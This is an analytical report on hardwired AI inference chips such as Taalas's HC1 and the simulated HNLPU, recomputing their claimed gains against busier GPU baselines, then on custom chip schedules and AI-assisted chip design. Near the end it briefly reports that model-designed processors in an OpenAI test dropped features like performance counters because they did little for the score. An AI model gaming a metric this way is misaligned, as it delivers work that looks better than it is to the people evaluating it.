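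Operators can also adjust the model's behaviour a little with low-rank adapters, or LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to their output. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds 16.8 million numbers. Its adapter might consist of two narrow tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent as many. The chip sends the input through both the fixed table and the narrow ones and adds the results. An adapter can teach a model a new style or a narrow task, but it generally can't turn an old model into a much better one.

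### Taalas's HC1

Taalas, founded in Canada in 2023, built HC1 as a technology demonstrator, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on a single chip made with a 6-nanometre process. At 815 square millimetres, the chip is about as large as a factory can print in one piece. It draws about 200 watts, and Taalas says it produces over 17,000 tokens a second for one user. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take about 0.06 seconds.

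HC1 stores its model compactly. The chip has 53 billion transistors, or fewer than seven per weight, including those not used for storage. Just storing a 3-bit weight in SRAM would take about 18 transistors.

HC1's speed is plausible because it avoids a limit on GPUs, which must read the model's weights from memory for each token. A single Nvidia B200 can read 8 terabytes a second, and the model takes up 4 gigabytes with 4-bit weights, so without multi-token prediction the GPU can produce at most 2,000 tokens a second for one user. HC1 is 8.5 times as fast as that limit. Its lead should be larger in practice, since GPUs rarely come close to the limit with a single user.

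Taalas also compares HC1 with chips that keep their weights in SRAM. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) puts it at about 10 times the speed of Cerebras's chip, with a twentieth of the cost to build and a tenth of the power. The power figure probably compares whole servers, because Taalas lists a 2.5-kilowatt server for HC1, and Liu and colleagues use 23 kilowatts for a Cerebras system. In Taalas's own speed chart, the H200 figure comes from Nvidia, the B200 figure from Taalas's own measurements, and the Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova figures from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. All are speeds for a single user, with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

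The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts HC1's cost at about $0.0075 per million tokens, 13 times less than the $0.10 that Cerebras was charging for the same model in February 2026. However, Cerebras's price depends on what customers will pay as well as on its hardware. At 200 watts and ordinary industrial prices, electricity for a million tokens costs about $0.0003, so nearly all of HC1's cost must come from the chip and the equipment around it.

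Taalas' largest claim, on its home page *The Model is The Computer*, is that hardwired models are 1,000 times more efficient than models that run as software. HC1's figures allow a rough check. At 200 watts and 17,000 tokens a second, HC1 uses about 0.012 joules per token. By the earlier calculation, an H100 running an 8-billion-weight model uses 0.38 joules per token for one user with short conversations, or 33 times as much. With ten users, the H100 uses about 4 times as much energy per token as HC1, and with 100 users about 1.5 times as much.

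These ratios leave out the H100's idle power, so the real gains are larger, especially with one user. If the H100 drew its full 700 watts while producing its theoretical maximum of 840 tokens a second for one user, HC1 would be 71 times as efficient. A GPU running badly tuned software could easily be several times less efficient than that, so a factor of several hundred is believable with a single user, but nobody who pays for a fleet of GPUs would run them that way.

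HC1 may also have unused capacity. While one layer works on a user's token, the other layers could work on other users' tokens if the chip has enough memory for their caches. Its total output could then exceed 17,000 tokens a second, and HC1 would compare better with a busy GPU.

However, HC1 does not run quite the same model as the GPU. To fit the model on one chip, Taalas stored its weights as 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and the answers are worse than the original model's. A 3-bit number has only eight possible values. A GPU could also use weights this short, which would leave it less data to read. With 3-bit weights throughout, the B200's single-user limit would rise to about 2,700 tokens a second, and HC1's lead over that limit would fall from 8.5 times to about 6 times. The fairest test would compare the chips' speeds when their answers are equally good.

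Taalas planned a mid-sized reasoning model as its second product, still on the HC1 platform, according to The Kaitchup. It would be more useful than Llama 3.1 8B, which was already old when HC1 appeared, but would still be well behind the best models. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, bought Taalas in 2026, so a large seller of general-purpose hardware now owns the specialised design, as with Groq's technology at Nvidia.

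### How much silicon a large model needs

A hardwired chip needs more silicon for every additional weight, whereas a GPU can run a larger model by using more of its memory. HC1 holds 8 billion weights, so a model with a trillion would need 125 of these chips. Their total area would be about 102,000 square millimetres, which is more than the area of a standard 300-millimetre wafer. By comparison, three of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips can hold a trillion weights in their HBM.

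Taalas expects to fit more weights on each chip than HC1 holds. Wccftech reports that the company's figures for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, assume 30 chips. That is about 22 billion weights per chip, or 2.8 times as many as on HC1. At that density, a trillion weights would need about 45 chips. The DeepSeek R1 system would produce 12,000 tokens a second for one user, at 7.6 cents per million tokens. HC1 remains the better guide to what Taalas has built, because these figures come from a simulation.

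The number of chips a model needs matters less to a company with enough users to keep them all busy. Someone who runs a small model for a few users can start with one chip, but a developer with a trillion-weight model must buy the whole set of chips before it can run the model at all. Adding even a little capacity then requires another whole set. A developer testing several models at once would need a set for each, while GPUs can switch between models in minutes.

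### HNLPU and the price of masks

Liu and colleagues, mostly at the Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing, designed HNLPU for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. The model has about 120 billion weights, most of them 4 bits long. If every weight had its own circuit for multiplying and adding, the model would need about 176,000 square millimetres of silicon in a 5-nanometre process, the area of over 200 of the largest possible chips.

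Identical chips can usually share one set of masks, but here each chip would contain different weights and need its own set, at about $30 million per set. The masks alone would cost more than $6 billion.

Their solution, which they call metal embedding, starts from the fact that a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. Each output number in GPT-OSS depends on 2,880 inputs, so many of those inputs share the same weight. The chip can add up the inputs that share a weight first and multiply only once. For example, suppose the inputs are 3, 5, 2 and 4, and their weights are 2, 1, 2 and 1. An ordinary circuit calculates

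3×2 + 5×1 + 2×2 + 4×1 = 19

while HNLPU calculates

2×(3 + 2) + 1×(5 + 4) = 19

The answer is the same, but it takes two multiplications instead of four. For the full 2,880 inputs, it takes 16. HNLPU also sends each number through the circuit one bit at a time, so it can add up a group of inputs by counting how many have a 1 in the current position.

This design stores each weight only as a wire from an input to one of the 16 groups, so the transistors can be identical everywhere. This makes the circuits about 15 times smaller, and the model fits on 16 chips of 827 square millimetres each. Sixteen full sets of masks would still cost $480 million.

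Liu and colleagues get the rest of the saving by putting those wires in four of the chip's upper metal layers. A chip has transistors at the bottom and layers of metal wiring above them. The lowest layers have the finest patterns, and printing them takes extreme ultraviolet light, which needs masks that cost five to eight times as much as ordinary ones. Because HNLPU's weights are all in the coarser upper layers, 60 of the 70 masks, including all the extreme ultraviolet ones, are the same for all 16 chips. This reduces the total cost of the masks to about $65 million, roughly a hundredth of the original $6 billion.

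To put a new version of the model on the chip, a developer could keep the shared masks and replace only those for the chip's upper layers, at a cost of about $37 million. But the new version would need the same number of layers as the old one, and tables of the same size. Liu and colleagues leave changes to the model's shape for future work, along with support for low-rank adapters and better protection against manufacturing faults.

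HNLPU's designers laid out the main circuits for a 5-nanometre process, checked that these would work at 1 gigahertz, and simulated the 16-chip system. In the simulation, it produced 249,960 tokens a second and used 6.9 kilowatts. If these results are accurate, HNLPU would have 5,555 times the throughput of an H100 and 1,047 times its energy efficiency.

The hardwired circuits that hold the weights cover 69 percent of each chip but use only 25 percent of its power in simulation, partly because GPT-OSS uses just 4 of the 128 experts (alternative blocks of weights) in each layer for each token. Most of the remaining power goes to the key-value cache, the HBM that holds the rest of it, and the links between chips. By Amdahl's law, the chip would be only 1.33 times as efficient even if the hardwired circuits used no power. A second large gain would therefore have to come from parts that GPUs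 also have.

### An H100 that produces 45 tokens a second

A ratio of 5,555 means that the H100 in the comparison produced 45 tokens a second. Liu and colleagues confirm this figure, which they measured on a real H100 with settings they report tuning for the best throughput. But 45 tokens a second is very low for this model. The weights take up about 60 gigabytes, which an H100 could read 56 times a second. The measured speed is therefore close to that of a GPU serving one user and reading the entire model for every token, even though the model needs only a small share of its experts for each token.

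Other measurements of the same model on the same GPU are far higher. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026) reports 29,600 tokens a second for eight H100s, or 3,700 each, on requests with about 4,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output. A single H100 produced 1,400 tokens a second, even though it has little memory left for users' conversations after loading the weights. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* reports 8,973 tokens a second per GPU when each user receives 50 tokens a second, on requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

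Like OpenAI's test, the SemiAnalysis figure counts both input and output tokens. It can still be fairly compared with HNLPU's 249,960 tokens a second, because HNLPU takes as long to process an input token as an output token. Its circuits form a pipeline of 216 stages, six for each of the model's 36 layers. Each stage works on one token for about 4 microseconds and then passes it on, so a token leaves the pipeline about every 4 microseconds, whether the tokens come from 216 users waiting for their next word or from one user's long question.

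HNLPU doesn't read weights from memory, so unlike a GPU, it gains nothing from having many input tokens available at once. Its advantage over a GPU is therefore largest when the question is short and the answer is long, and smallest in the opposite case.

The table recalculates the claims with each baseline. It uses 1.3 kilowatts for the H100, including its share of the server's power, as Liu and colleagues did. SemiAnalysis's figures imply a similar 1.37 kilowatts.

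| H100 baseline | Tokens per second per H100 | HNLPU's gain in throughput | Gain per unit of silicon area | Gain in tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 45 | 5,555 times | 342 times | 1,047 times |
| Bercovich and colleagues, 4,000 tokens in and 4,000 out | 3,700 | 68 times | 4.2 times | 13 times |
| SemiAnalysis, 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out | 8,973 | 28 times | 1.7 times | 5 times |

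If Bercovich and colleagues counted only output tokens, the gains in their row would be half as large, because HNLPU would spend half its time on input. In the SemiAnalysis test, the H100 processed 8,000 input tokens a second while producing about 1,000 output tokens a second. Comparing only that output with HNLPU's 249,960 tokens a second gives much larger gains, 250 times in throughput and 47 times in energy, but it leaves out the H100's work on input, and HNLPU would be processing no input.

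The gain per unit of silicon is small because a hardwired chip needs a separate circuit for every weight, and most of these circuits are idle at any moment. A GPU has far fewer arithmetic units but reuses them across the whole model. HNLPU needs 16 large chips, so its 28-fold gain in throughput is only a 1.7-fold gain per unit of area. For a developer short of wafers, Jalapeño offers about the same gain over a newer GPU and remains programmable.

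HNLPU would give each user more than four times the highest speed in SemiAnalysis's H100 results, without reducing its own total output. When all 216 places in the line are full, each user receives about 1,157 tokens a second. The H100 results end at about 250 tokens a second per user, and at 197 the GPU's total throughput, including input, has already fallen to 2,636 tokens a second.

The recalculated gains might still be too high for long conversations. Liu and colleagues assumed conversations of about 2,000 tokens. Even if the chips stored the key-value cache as 8-bit numbers, 216 such conversations would need about 8.7 gigabytes, and the 16 chips have only 5.1 gigabytes of fast memory for it. At 9,000 tokens each, the conversations would need about 36 gigabytes. Most of that would have to be read from HBM, which might slow the whole line down.

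The same caution applies to the comparison with Cerebras, which HNLPU supposedly outperforms by a factor of 85. Liu and colleagues measured 2,940 tokens a second through Cerebras's public cloud service. A customer can see how fast their own answer arrives, but not how many others the machine is serving at the same time.

The H100 is also an old baseline. SemiAnalysis reports that a GB200 processes 42,816 tokens a second on this model at 113 tokens a second per user, about eight times as many as an H100 at the same speed. HNLPU's total is 5.8 times that of a single GB200, but HNLPU has 16 large pieces of silicon and a GB200 has two. The GB200 therefore processes about 37 percent more tokens per piece.

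HNLPU also has almost no lead in energy efficiency on this kind of work. Its 16 chips draw 4.9 kilowatts and produce about 51,000 tokens a second per kilowatt of chip power. In OpenAI's test of the same model, the GB200 produced 45,000 and Jalapeño 85,000 per kilowatt of rated power. Jalapeño uses a newer manufacturing process, which would also improve a hardwired chip. Still, Jalapeño is an existing programmable chip, and it is ahead of the simulated HNLPU here, at least for users who accept slower answers. HNLPU would do better on requests with more output.

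### What HNLPU would cost to own

Liu and colleagues estimate a one-off cost of $184 million for HNLPU, about a third of it for masks. The rest covers wafers, testing, packaging, design tools and services. They then compare the three-year cost of eight HNLPU systems with that of 10,000 H100s.

| | Eight HNLPU systems | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and design | $186 million | $485 million |
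| Two yearly updates of the weights | $89 million | None |
| Electricity for three years | $0.2 million | $45 million |
| Total | $275 million | $530 million |

They also credit the HNLPU systems with 4.44 times the throughput, which gives 8.57 times as much throughput per dollar with yearly updates and 12.65 times as much without. But the 4.44 comes from (8 × 249,960) / (10,000 × 45), so the whole comparison depends on the same low figure for H100 throughput.

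The result reverses when the baseline is a busy H100. Eight HNLPU systems would replace about 540 H100s at the speed Bercovich and colleagues measured, or about 220 at the speed in SemiAnalysis's test. By Liu and colleagues' own prices, each H100 costs about $53,000 over three years, so 540 would cost $29 million and 220 would cost $12 million. The HNLPU systems would cost 10 to 23 times as much.

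Most of HNLPU's cost is one-off, though, so a larger order would be much more cost-effective. The $275 million would pay for about 5,200 H100s. To save money, a developer would have to replace more H100s than that, because it would also have to pay for the additional HNLPU chips. That is a large order for most companies, but not for the biggest AI developers. At that scale, the cost of the masks matters less than the amount of useful work each wafer does, which HNLPU increases only by a factor of a few.

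Liu and colleagues revised the paper in January 2026. They lowered the one-off cost to between $59 million and $124 million and raised the gain in cost-effectiveness to between 42 and 80 times, now measured against H100 clusters the size of OpenAI's. They kept the claims of 5,555 times the throughput and 1,047 times the energy efficiency, which suggests that the H100 in the comparison still produces 45 tokens a second. If the new cost estimate also uses that figure, HNLPU would be only 0.2 to 1.0 times as cost-effective as H100s under the two faster baselines. It would then at best cost as much as H100s for the same work, even on a very large order.

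The one-off cost also rises with the size of the model, but less than proportionally. In the original version of the paper, it was $38 million for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and $462 million for the trillion-weight Kimi K2, or about 12 times as much for a model 125 times as large.

### Which gains appear in both designs

HC1 and HNLPU store their weights differently but reach a similar density of about 8 billion weights per very large chip. A third team using similar manufacturing processes and 4-bit weights would be unlikely to do many times better, so Taalas's plan to hold 22 billion weights per chip is one of its more ambitious claims.

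The density comes mainly from combining storage and arithmetic. Liu and colleagues tested this by laying out one small table of weights in several ways. Encoding the weights in metal wiring took 0.95 times the area of the SRAM needed to store them, and the arithmetic needed no additional space. Giving each weight its own multiplier took 14.3 times the area of the SRAM. This version was much faster than fetching the weights from SRAM, but it leaked more power because it was so large.

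Both designs are also fast for a single user because they remove the weight reads. That speed may not require hardwiring, though. In *From LLM to Silicon*, Ganti and Xu (2026), of the chip-design company XgenSilicon, used machine learning to search for a good programmable chip for Llama 3.1 8B. They estimate that their best 3-nanometre design would produce 29,809 tokens a second, which is faster than HC1, while keeping the weights as 16-bit numbers. The weights are in rewritable memory on the chip, so its owner could replace them.

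That memory would have to hold 15 gigabytes. At the density of HNLPU's cache memory, it would cover about 6,500 square millimetres, or eight times the area of HC1. Ganti and Xu estimated the speed from formulas for arithmetic, memory and the on-chip network, and they allowed for a speedup of up to two times from guessing several tokens ahead. Cerebras also keeps this model's weights in on-chip memory but reaches only about an eighth of HC1's speed, so real delays would probably make the chip considerably slower than estimated. If the estimate is roughly right, however, much of the speed comes from keeping weights on the chip, and hardwiring mainly reduces the silicon needed to do so.

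Neither design is good evidence that a fixed power supply could support a hundred times more total work. HC1 comes close to a hundredfold gain only when compared with a GPU serving one user, and HNLPU exceeds it only when compared with an H100 producing 45 tokens a second. Compared with a GPU serving enough users to keep it fully busy, HC1 does about 1.5 times as much work with the same energy, before counting the GPU's idle power, and HNLPU does 5 to 13 times as much.

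GPU owners can also gain speed by changing the model. Bercovich and colleagues at Nvidia started from GPT-OSS 120B and removed about a quarter of its experts. Of the 18 layers that attend to the whole conversation, they limited 8 to the last 8,192 tokens. After some further training, the smaller model scored about as well as the original on average, and eight H100s ran it 1.22 times as fast on short requests and 1.63 times as fast on long ones. On a single H100, where the original had too little memory to serve many users, the smaller model ran 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast. Anyone with GPUs can download this version and use it the same day. By contrast, Taalas says it needs about two months to put a new model on its chips, and HNLPU's cheaper update would not work because the new model has a different shape.

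## How long custom chips have taken from first design to working fleet

OpenAI began hiring engineers for its Jalapeño chip in mid-2024 and planned to put the first chips into service at the end of 2026, about 30 months later. The nine months that the company advertises covers only the time from the first circuit code to tape-out. Even if AI had designed the chip instantly, the remaining steps would have taken about 14 months. A company that buys GPUs avoids most of this wait because the manufacturer has already developed the chips.

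### The stages of a chip project

A project starts with hiring and architecture, in which a small group decides what work the chip should do, how much arithmetic and memory it needs, and which manufacturing process to use. Logic designers then describe every circuit in code called RTL (register-transfer level), usually written in Verilog. Verification engineers simulate the circuits to look for errors, and layout engineers work out where to put billions of transistors and the wires between them.

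After tape-out, the factory makes the masks and builds up the wafers layer by layer. A packaging company cuts out the chips and mounts each one beside its HBM. Engineers then test the first chips and get software running on them, which they call bring-up.

| Stage | Typical time | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and architecture | 3 to 9 months | Nothing |
| Logic design and verification | 9 to 15 months | A rough architecture |
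| Physical layout | 6 to 9 months, mostly alongside logic design | The first finished blocks of logic |
| Wafer processing | 14 to 20 weeks | Tape-out and masks |
| Packaging and testing | About 6 weeks | Finished wafers and memory |
| Bring-up and software | Weeks to several months | The first working chips |
| First production batch | Another 20 to 26 weeks | Usually, tests of the first chips |

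The design figures are rough, because companies divide the work differently. Tom's Hardware puts the usual time to design such a chip from scratch at one and a half to two years. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, published the wafer and packaging figures in 2021 for advanced chips. They are plausible for a chip like HNLPU, whose design needs 70 masks. At 14 to 20 weeks, the factory would have 1.4 to 2 days per mask to coat the wafer, print the pattern, etch it, clean it and measure the result.

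The design stages overlap a lot. Jalapeño's engineers were still making major changes on the day they froze the RTL, according to ServeTheHome. The stages after tape-out overlap much less, because the factory has to make the transistors before the wiring above them, and the chip has to be made before it can be packaged. Programmers can write software earlier and test it on a simulated chip, but simulations run far too slowly to show how a whole language model will perform. The data centre is the main thing a company can build entirely in parallel with the chip.

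Verification takes so long because an error found after tape-out may require new masks and another manufacturing run. In a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, which sells chip-design software, only 14 percent of chip projects had a first version good enough to go into production, and 75 percent were behind schedule. The survey covered all kinds of chips, so the rates for AI chips may differ, but a plan that assumes no errors is optimistic.

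### What "nine months" means for Jalapeño

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it had taken Jalapeño "from design to production in nine months". The nine months ended at tape-out, as the same announcement says further down, and production had not yet started. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) counts the nine months from the first RTL, so that figure excludes the architecture work.

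| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First RTL | Tape-out, late 2025 | 9 months |
| Architecture concept, late 2024 | Tape-out | About 12 months |
| First hiring, mid-2024 | Tape-out | About 16 months |
| Architecture concept | First chips back from the factory, May 2026 | Under 20 months |
| First hiring | First deployment, planned for the end of 2026 | About 30 months |

The 16-month figure comes from Shan and colleagues, who consider it extremely fast. OpenAI and Broadcom may have started even earlier. When they announced their agreement in October 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that they had already been working together for over 18 months, which would mean since about April 2024. The agreement covers 10 gigawatts of custom chips over several generations, with full deployment by the end of 2029, which would be more than five and a half years after the collaboration began.

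Reports disagree about when OpenAI's first chips arrived. ServeTheHome describes an OpenAI timeline that shows its Codex model running on them in early 2026. May is more likely, because OpenAI's Richard Ho told Tom's Hardware that engineers had two months between the first sample and the Hot Chips conference in late August. May would also be about six months after tape-out, which fits the usual factory times.

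In August, OpenAI had working samples but was still doing production qualification, which tests whether a chip will run reliably for years and whether the factory can make it consistently. A revised version was already in production. Wafers started in August would become packaged chips around the turn of the year, which fits OpenAI's plan for a small deployment in late 2026 and a wider one in 2027.

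By the start of December, OpenAI had not announced that deployment had begun. On 1 December, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report by The Information that the company was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a data centre it would lease. At 160 kilowatts for every 128 chips, 300 megawatts would run about 240,000 of them, or somewhat fewer if the figure includes cooling. Two and a half years after OpenAI began hiring, the data centre's owner was still negotiating loans to build out the site. The report also mentioned other projects.

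### Faster, slower and cancelled programmes

The table compares how long several programmes took from the start of work to first use. Companies rarely publish exact dates, so some intervals are approximate.

| Chip | Work started | First use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU | 2013 | In data centres by 2015 | 15 months |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | Mid-2024 | Planned for the end of 2026 | About 30 months |
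| Taalas's HC1 | 2023, when the company was founded | Public demonstration in February 2026 | 2 to 3 years |
| Microsoft's Maia 100 | 2019, according to The Information | 2024 | 4 to 5 years |
| Tesla's Dojo | By April 2019, when Elon Musk mentioned it | Production from July 2023 | More than 4 years |

Google's first TPU was the fastest by a wide margin, and Google's engineers designed it without help from language models. According to Jouppi and colleagues, they designed, verified, built and deployed it in 15 months. The first version worked well enough to ship without new masks, and Google later reported that it had applications running at full speed in its data centres 22 days after testing the first chip. But the TPU was a much simpler chip than Jalapeño. It had no HBM and came on a card that fitted into Google's existing servers, whereas OpenAI had to connect 128 chips into one system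 and write software for models whose weights are split across many chips.

Even an experienced company can still take years to go from announcing a chip to running a large fleet. Amazon began selling access to its own AI chips in 2019 and announced Trainium2 in November 2023. Customers could rent the new chip from December 2024. In October 2025, 23 months after the announcement, Amazon switched on a cluster of nearly 500,000 of them. The design work had started well before the announcement.

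However, experienced companies can work on several generations at once. In August 2026, OpenAI described its second-generation chip as deep in development and its third as taking shape. This way, a company might release a new chip every year even if each one takes two and a half years. Nvidia does the same with its GPUs, so releasing custom chips regularly helps a developer keep up with GPU progress more than get ahead of it.

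In June 2025, The Information reported that mass production of Microsoft's successor to its Maia 100 chip had slipped by at least six months, from 2025 to 2026. It attributed the delay to unexpected design changes, too few staff and high turnover, and said the chip would fall well short of Nvidia's Blackwell. Microsoft announced the chip as Maia 200 in January 2026, with the first machines already installed in Iowa. Microsoft said that getting from the first chips to the first rack in a data centre had taken less than half as long as in comparable programmes, so the delay seems to have come from the design stage. AI might have made up for some of the missing staff at that stage, but it couldn't have stopped managers from changing the requirements.

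Tesla cancelled Dojo, a computer for training the networks that drive its cars, two years after it entered production. Musk disbanded the team in August 2025 and called the planned second version an "evolutionary dead end", because the chips Tesla was designing for its cars and robots had become good enough to do much of the same work. About 20 engineers had left to found their own company. In January 2026 Musk said that Tesla would restart work on a third version.

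Meta dropped an early inference chip in 2022 after a small test deployment went badly, according to Reuters, and then ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs. It used later chips of its own to choose which posts and advertisements to show, and in March 2025 it was testing its first chip for training. As Meta's first attempt shows, a company whose chip fails orders GPUs later than it would have otherwise, a delay that the table leaves out.

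Jalapeño's 30 months is therefore a fast schedule for a modern AI chip. Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking to set up its own chip-design effort, according to Axios. If Anthropic started then and matched OpenAI's pace, its first chips would enter service in early 2029.

### Why Taalas can change a model in two months

Taalas says it can turn a model it has never seen before into working chips in two months. This is much shorter than any schedule in the table because Taalas uses the same base chip for each model and changes only two layers of metal wiring, which determine the weights. The transistors, the memory for users' conversations and the rest of the wiring stay the same.

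The factory can therefore process wafers up to the first layer that changes and store them. When a new model arrives, Taalas needs new masks for two layers, and the factory finishes the stored wafers, which are already mostly complete. At up to two days per mask, the two layers would take less than a week, plus some time for any layers above them. Packaging and testing take about six weeks on a typical chip, so two months in total is plausible, especially because HC1 has no HBM to attach.

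The two months don't include designing the base chip, which took Taalas more than two years. The new model must also fit the base chip's existing circuits, and one with a very different structure may need a new base chip. HNLPU's cheaper weight updates depend on a similar shortcut, but nobody has tried it in a factory.

Two months is still a long time for some developers. If a company releases a better model every six months and sends each one to the factory the day training ends, customers can use the hardwired version for only four months before the next model appears. The company would also need a new set of chips for each model. Hardwiring therefore suits models that customers will keep using after newer ones appear, such as a small model for transcribing speech.

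### How long it takes to get GPUs

A company that rents GPUs can start using a few within minutes, if its cloud provider has any free. Buying a large number takes longer, and the wait depends on demand. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated in February 2024 that buyers of Nvidia's H100 waited three to four months, down from eight to eleven months in late 2023. Installation can be quick once the hardware arrives. In 2024, Musk's company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days.

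The longest of these waits, 11 months, is much shorter than 30 months, and also shorter than the 14 months OpenAI allowed between Jalapeño's tape-out and its first deployment.

Design problems can delay GPUs too. In August 2024 Nvidia said it had changed a mask for its Blackwell GPUs because too few of the chips were usable, and press reports put the delay at about three months. But customers could keep buying the previous generation in the meantime. A developer waiting for its own first chip has no previous generation, so it has to buy or rent someone else's hardware.

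OpenAI intends to buy Google's TPUs as part of an effort to add computing power quickly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026). OpenAI had by then tested its own chip, Jalapeño, against Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs with very good results. Buying a rival's chips was still worth considering because Jalapeño would not be available in large numbers for some time.

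Custom chips are at less of a disadvantage to GPUs when data centres are scarce. If a building with enough electricity won't be ready for two years, a company can design a chip while it waits and lose little time. OpenAI's talks about the 300-megawatt site suggest that finance and construction may delay its fleet as much as the chips do. Those delays apply to GPUs too, so designing chips faster wouldn't remove them.

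### What AI did on Jalapeño

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which describes how its models improved circuits in Jalapeño and in chips from AMD. Most of the improvements made circuits smaller. IT之家's *OpenAI 发布芯片设计最新成果*, a Chinese summary, reports that the models' changes reduced the circuit area of Jalapeño's vector units by about 13 percent and that of its matrix units by 10 percent. One new multiplier was about 15 percent smaller than the old one and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. These circuits are in the manufactured chip, so the evidence goes beyond simulation.

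Engineers used XLS, a tool Google originally developed, to describe parts of the chip in something close to an ordinary programming language. XLS then translated the descriptions into Verilog. This approach suited language models, which are good at writing code, and let engineers ask for a change, measure the result and try again. According to Infobae, the models OpenAI used near the end of the project could work directly in Verilog and were close to operating some design tools on their own.

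The models also helped with software after the chips arrived. In one test, they worked on code for attention, the part of a language model that uses information from earlier tokens, and raised its performance from 0.31 percent of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94 percent in about 40 hours. Experts can take weeks to write and tune this kind of code by hand, so the models may save at least as much time on software as on circuit design.

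People still did much of the work. OpenAI's team averaged just under 100 people, who chose the architecture, decided which circuits the models should work on and checked the results. Broadcom did most of the physical design. OpenAI said in June that its models had sped up "parts of" the design and optimisation.

Roach (2026), in *'This is how AI should be used'*, reports that OpenAI cut typical development time in half. This is true if one compares nine months with the usual 18 to 24. But the usual figure probably includes some architecture work. If so, it should be compared with the 12 months from Jalapeño's first concept to tape-out, which would make the saving 6 to 12 months, or a third to a half. Counting from the first hiring would reduce the saving to 2 to 8 months.

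Factors other than AI also contributed to that saving. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom reuses a lot of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next, and Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* attributes much of the speed to Broadcom's decade of packaging experience. The Straits Times notes that Google veterans helped create the chip, including Ho, who had worked on TPUs. Shan and colleagues believe AI made a real difference, but they also mention a strong team, plenty of money and pragmatic decisions. The size of AI's contribution is uncertain because nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison.

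OpenAI's work with AMD gives a slightly better measure of time saved. AMD's engineers had already heavily optimised the circuits of its next flagship GPU, and OpenAI's models improved them by up to a further 14 percent on a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI estimates that this compressed about a year of optimisation into less than five months, a speedup of at least 2.4 times. AMD included some of the changes in designs it had recently sent to the factory and saved others for later products. The speedup applies only to optimisation, which is one part of the design stage. The work also improved a GPU, which raised the baseline custom chips have to beat.

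### AlphaChip and the dispute about it

Google was using AI in chip design by 2021. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues trained a neural network to arrange large blocks of memory on part of a chip. The arrangement determines how long the wires are, and longer wires use more power and slow the chip down. The network learned by trial and error, with a higher score for shorter wires and less crowding. The paper reports that in under six hours it could produce a layout at least as good as one that had taken human experts months.

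Cheng, Kahng and colleagues doubted the comparison and tried to reproduce the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). In their tests, simulated annealing, a much older search method, usually did at least as well, and a commercial design tool did better. Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had not first trained the network on other chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too early. Nature, which had published the original paper, reviewed it and published an addendum but did not retract it.

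Google now calls the system AlphaChip. The company says AlphaChip arranged 10 blocks of one TPU in 2023 and 25 blocks of the Trillium TPU a year later, and that the wires in its Trillium layouts were 6.2 percent shorter than those in the human experts' layouts. This is good evidence that AlphaChip is useful in real projects, but it doesn't show whether AlphaChip is better than the best competing software, which is what the critics disputed. That comparison matters for the schedule because a company without AlphaChip loses little time if a commercial tool can also produce a good layout in hours. With either tool, people still have to design and verify the circuits inside the blocks, connect the blocks and check the finished layout.

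### AI agents that design whole processors

In 2026 several groups gave AI systems a larger task, designing a complete processor. The start-up Verkor gave its agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word description of a small CPU that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. The agent wrote the RTL, tested it, fixed the errors it found and produced a finished layout in about 12 hours without human help. Verkor estimated that the CPU would run at about 1.5 gigahertz.

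The layout used ASAP7, a set of rules that universities use to imitate a 7-nanometre process, so no factory can make a chip from it. devtake, a technology blog, compares going from such a layout to a real tape-out with going from compiling a program to shipping core operating-system code that must keep working for 100 million users. The CPU was also far smaller than an AI accelerator and had no HBM or links to other chips. RISC-V already has extensive public tests that an agent can use to check its work, whereas a company designing a new kind of accelerator has to write most of its tests itself.

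In a larger experiment, OpenAI had its models speed up two small RISC-V processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, with a budget of about 112,000 tokens per attempt. A design's score was the number of instructions it ran per second on programs the models had not seen. It scored zero if it gave wrong answers or took up more than 16 times the original area. With about the same budget, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about twice as high on PicoRV32 as GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model from the same year.

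All five models did better when OpenAI gave them only a written specification and let them design a processor from scratch. Part of the improvement may be an artefact of the test. OpenAI noted that the new designs sometimes left out features the originals had, such as counters engineers use to measure performance, because these did little for the score. It said the test would be closer to real chip design if it required those features, limited the area more strictly and rechecked the timing after physical layout. The clock speeds were only estimates from free software.

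Ganti and Xu automated an earlier step, the choice of architecture. Their program adjusts the number of cores, the memory in each and how the model is divided among them, and scores the result on speed, power and area. It did this for seven manufacturing processes, from 28 to 3 nanometres, without manual retuning. They contrast this with the months of manual coding and verification in an ordinary project. But the program's results are estimates, and an engineer would have to verify the circuits in detail before anyone spent millions of dollars on masks.

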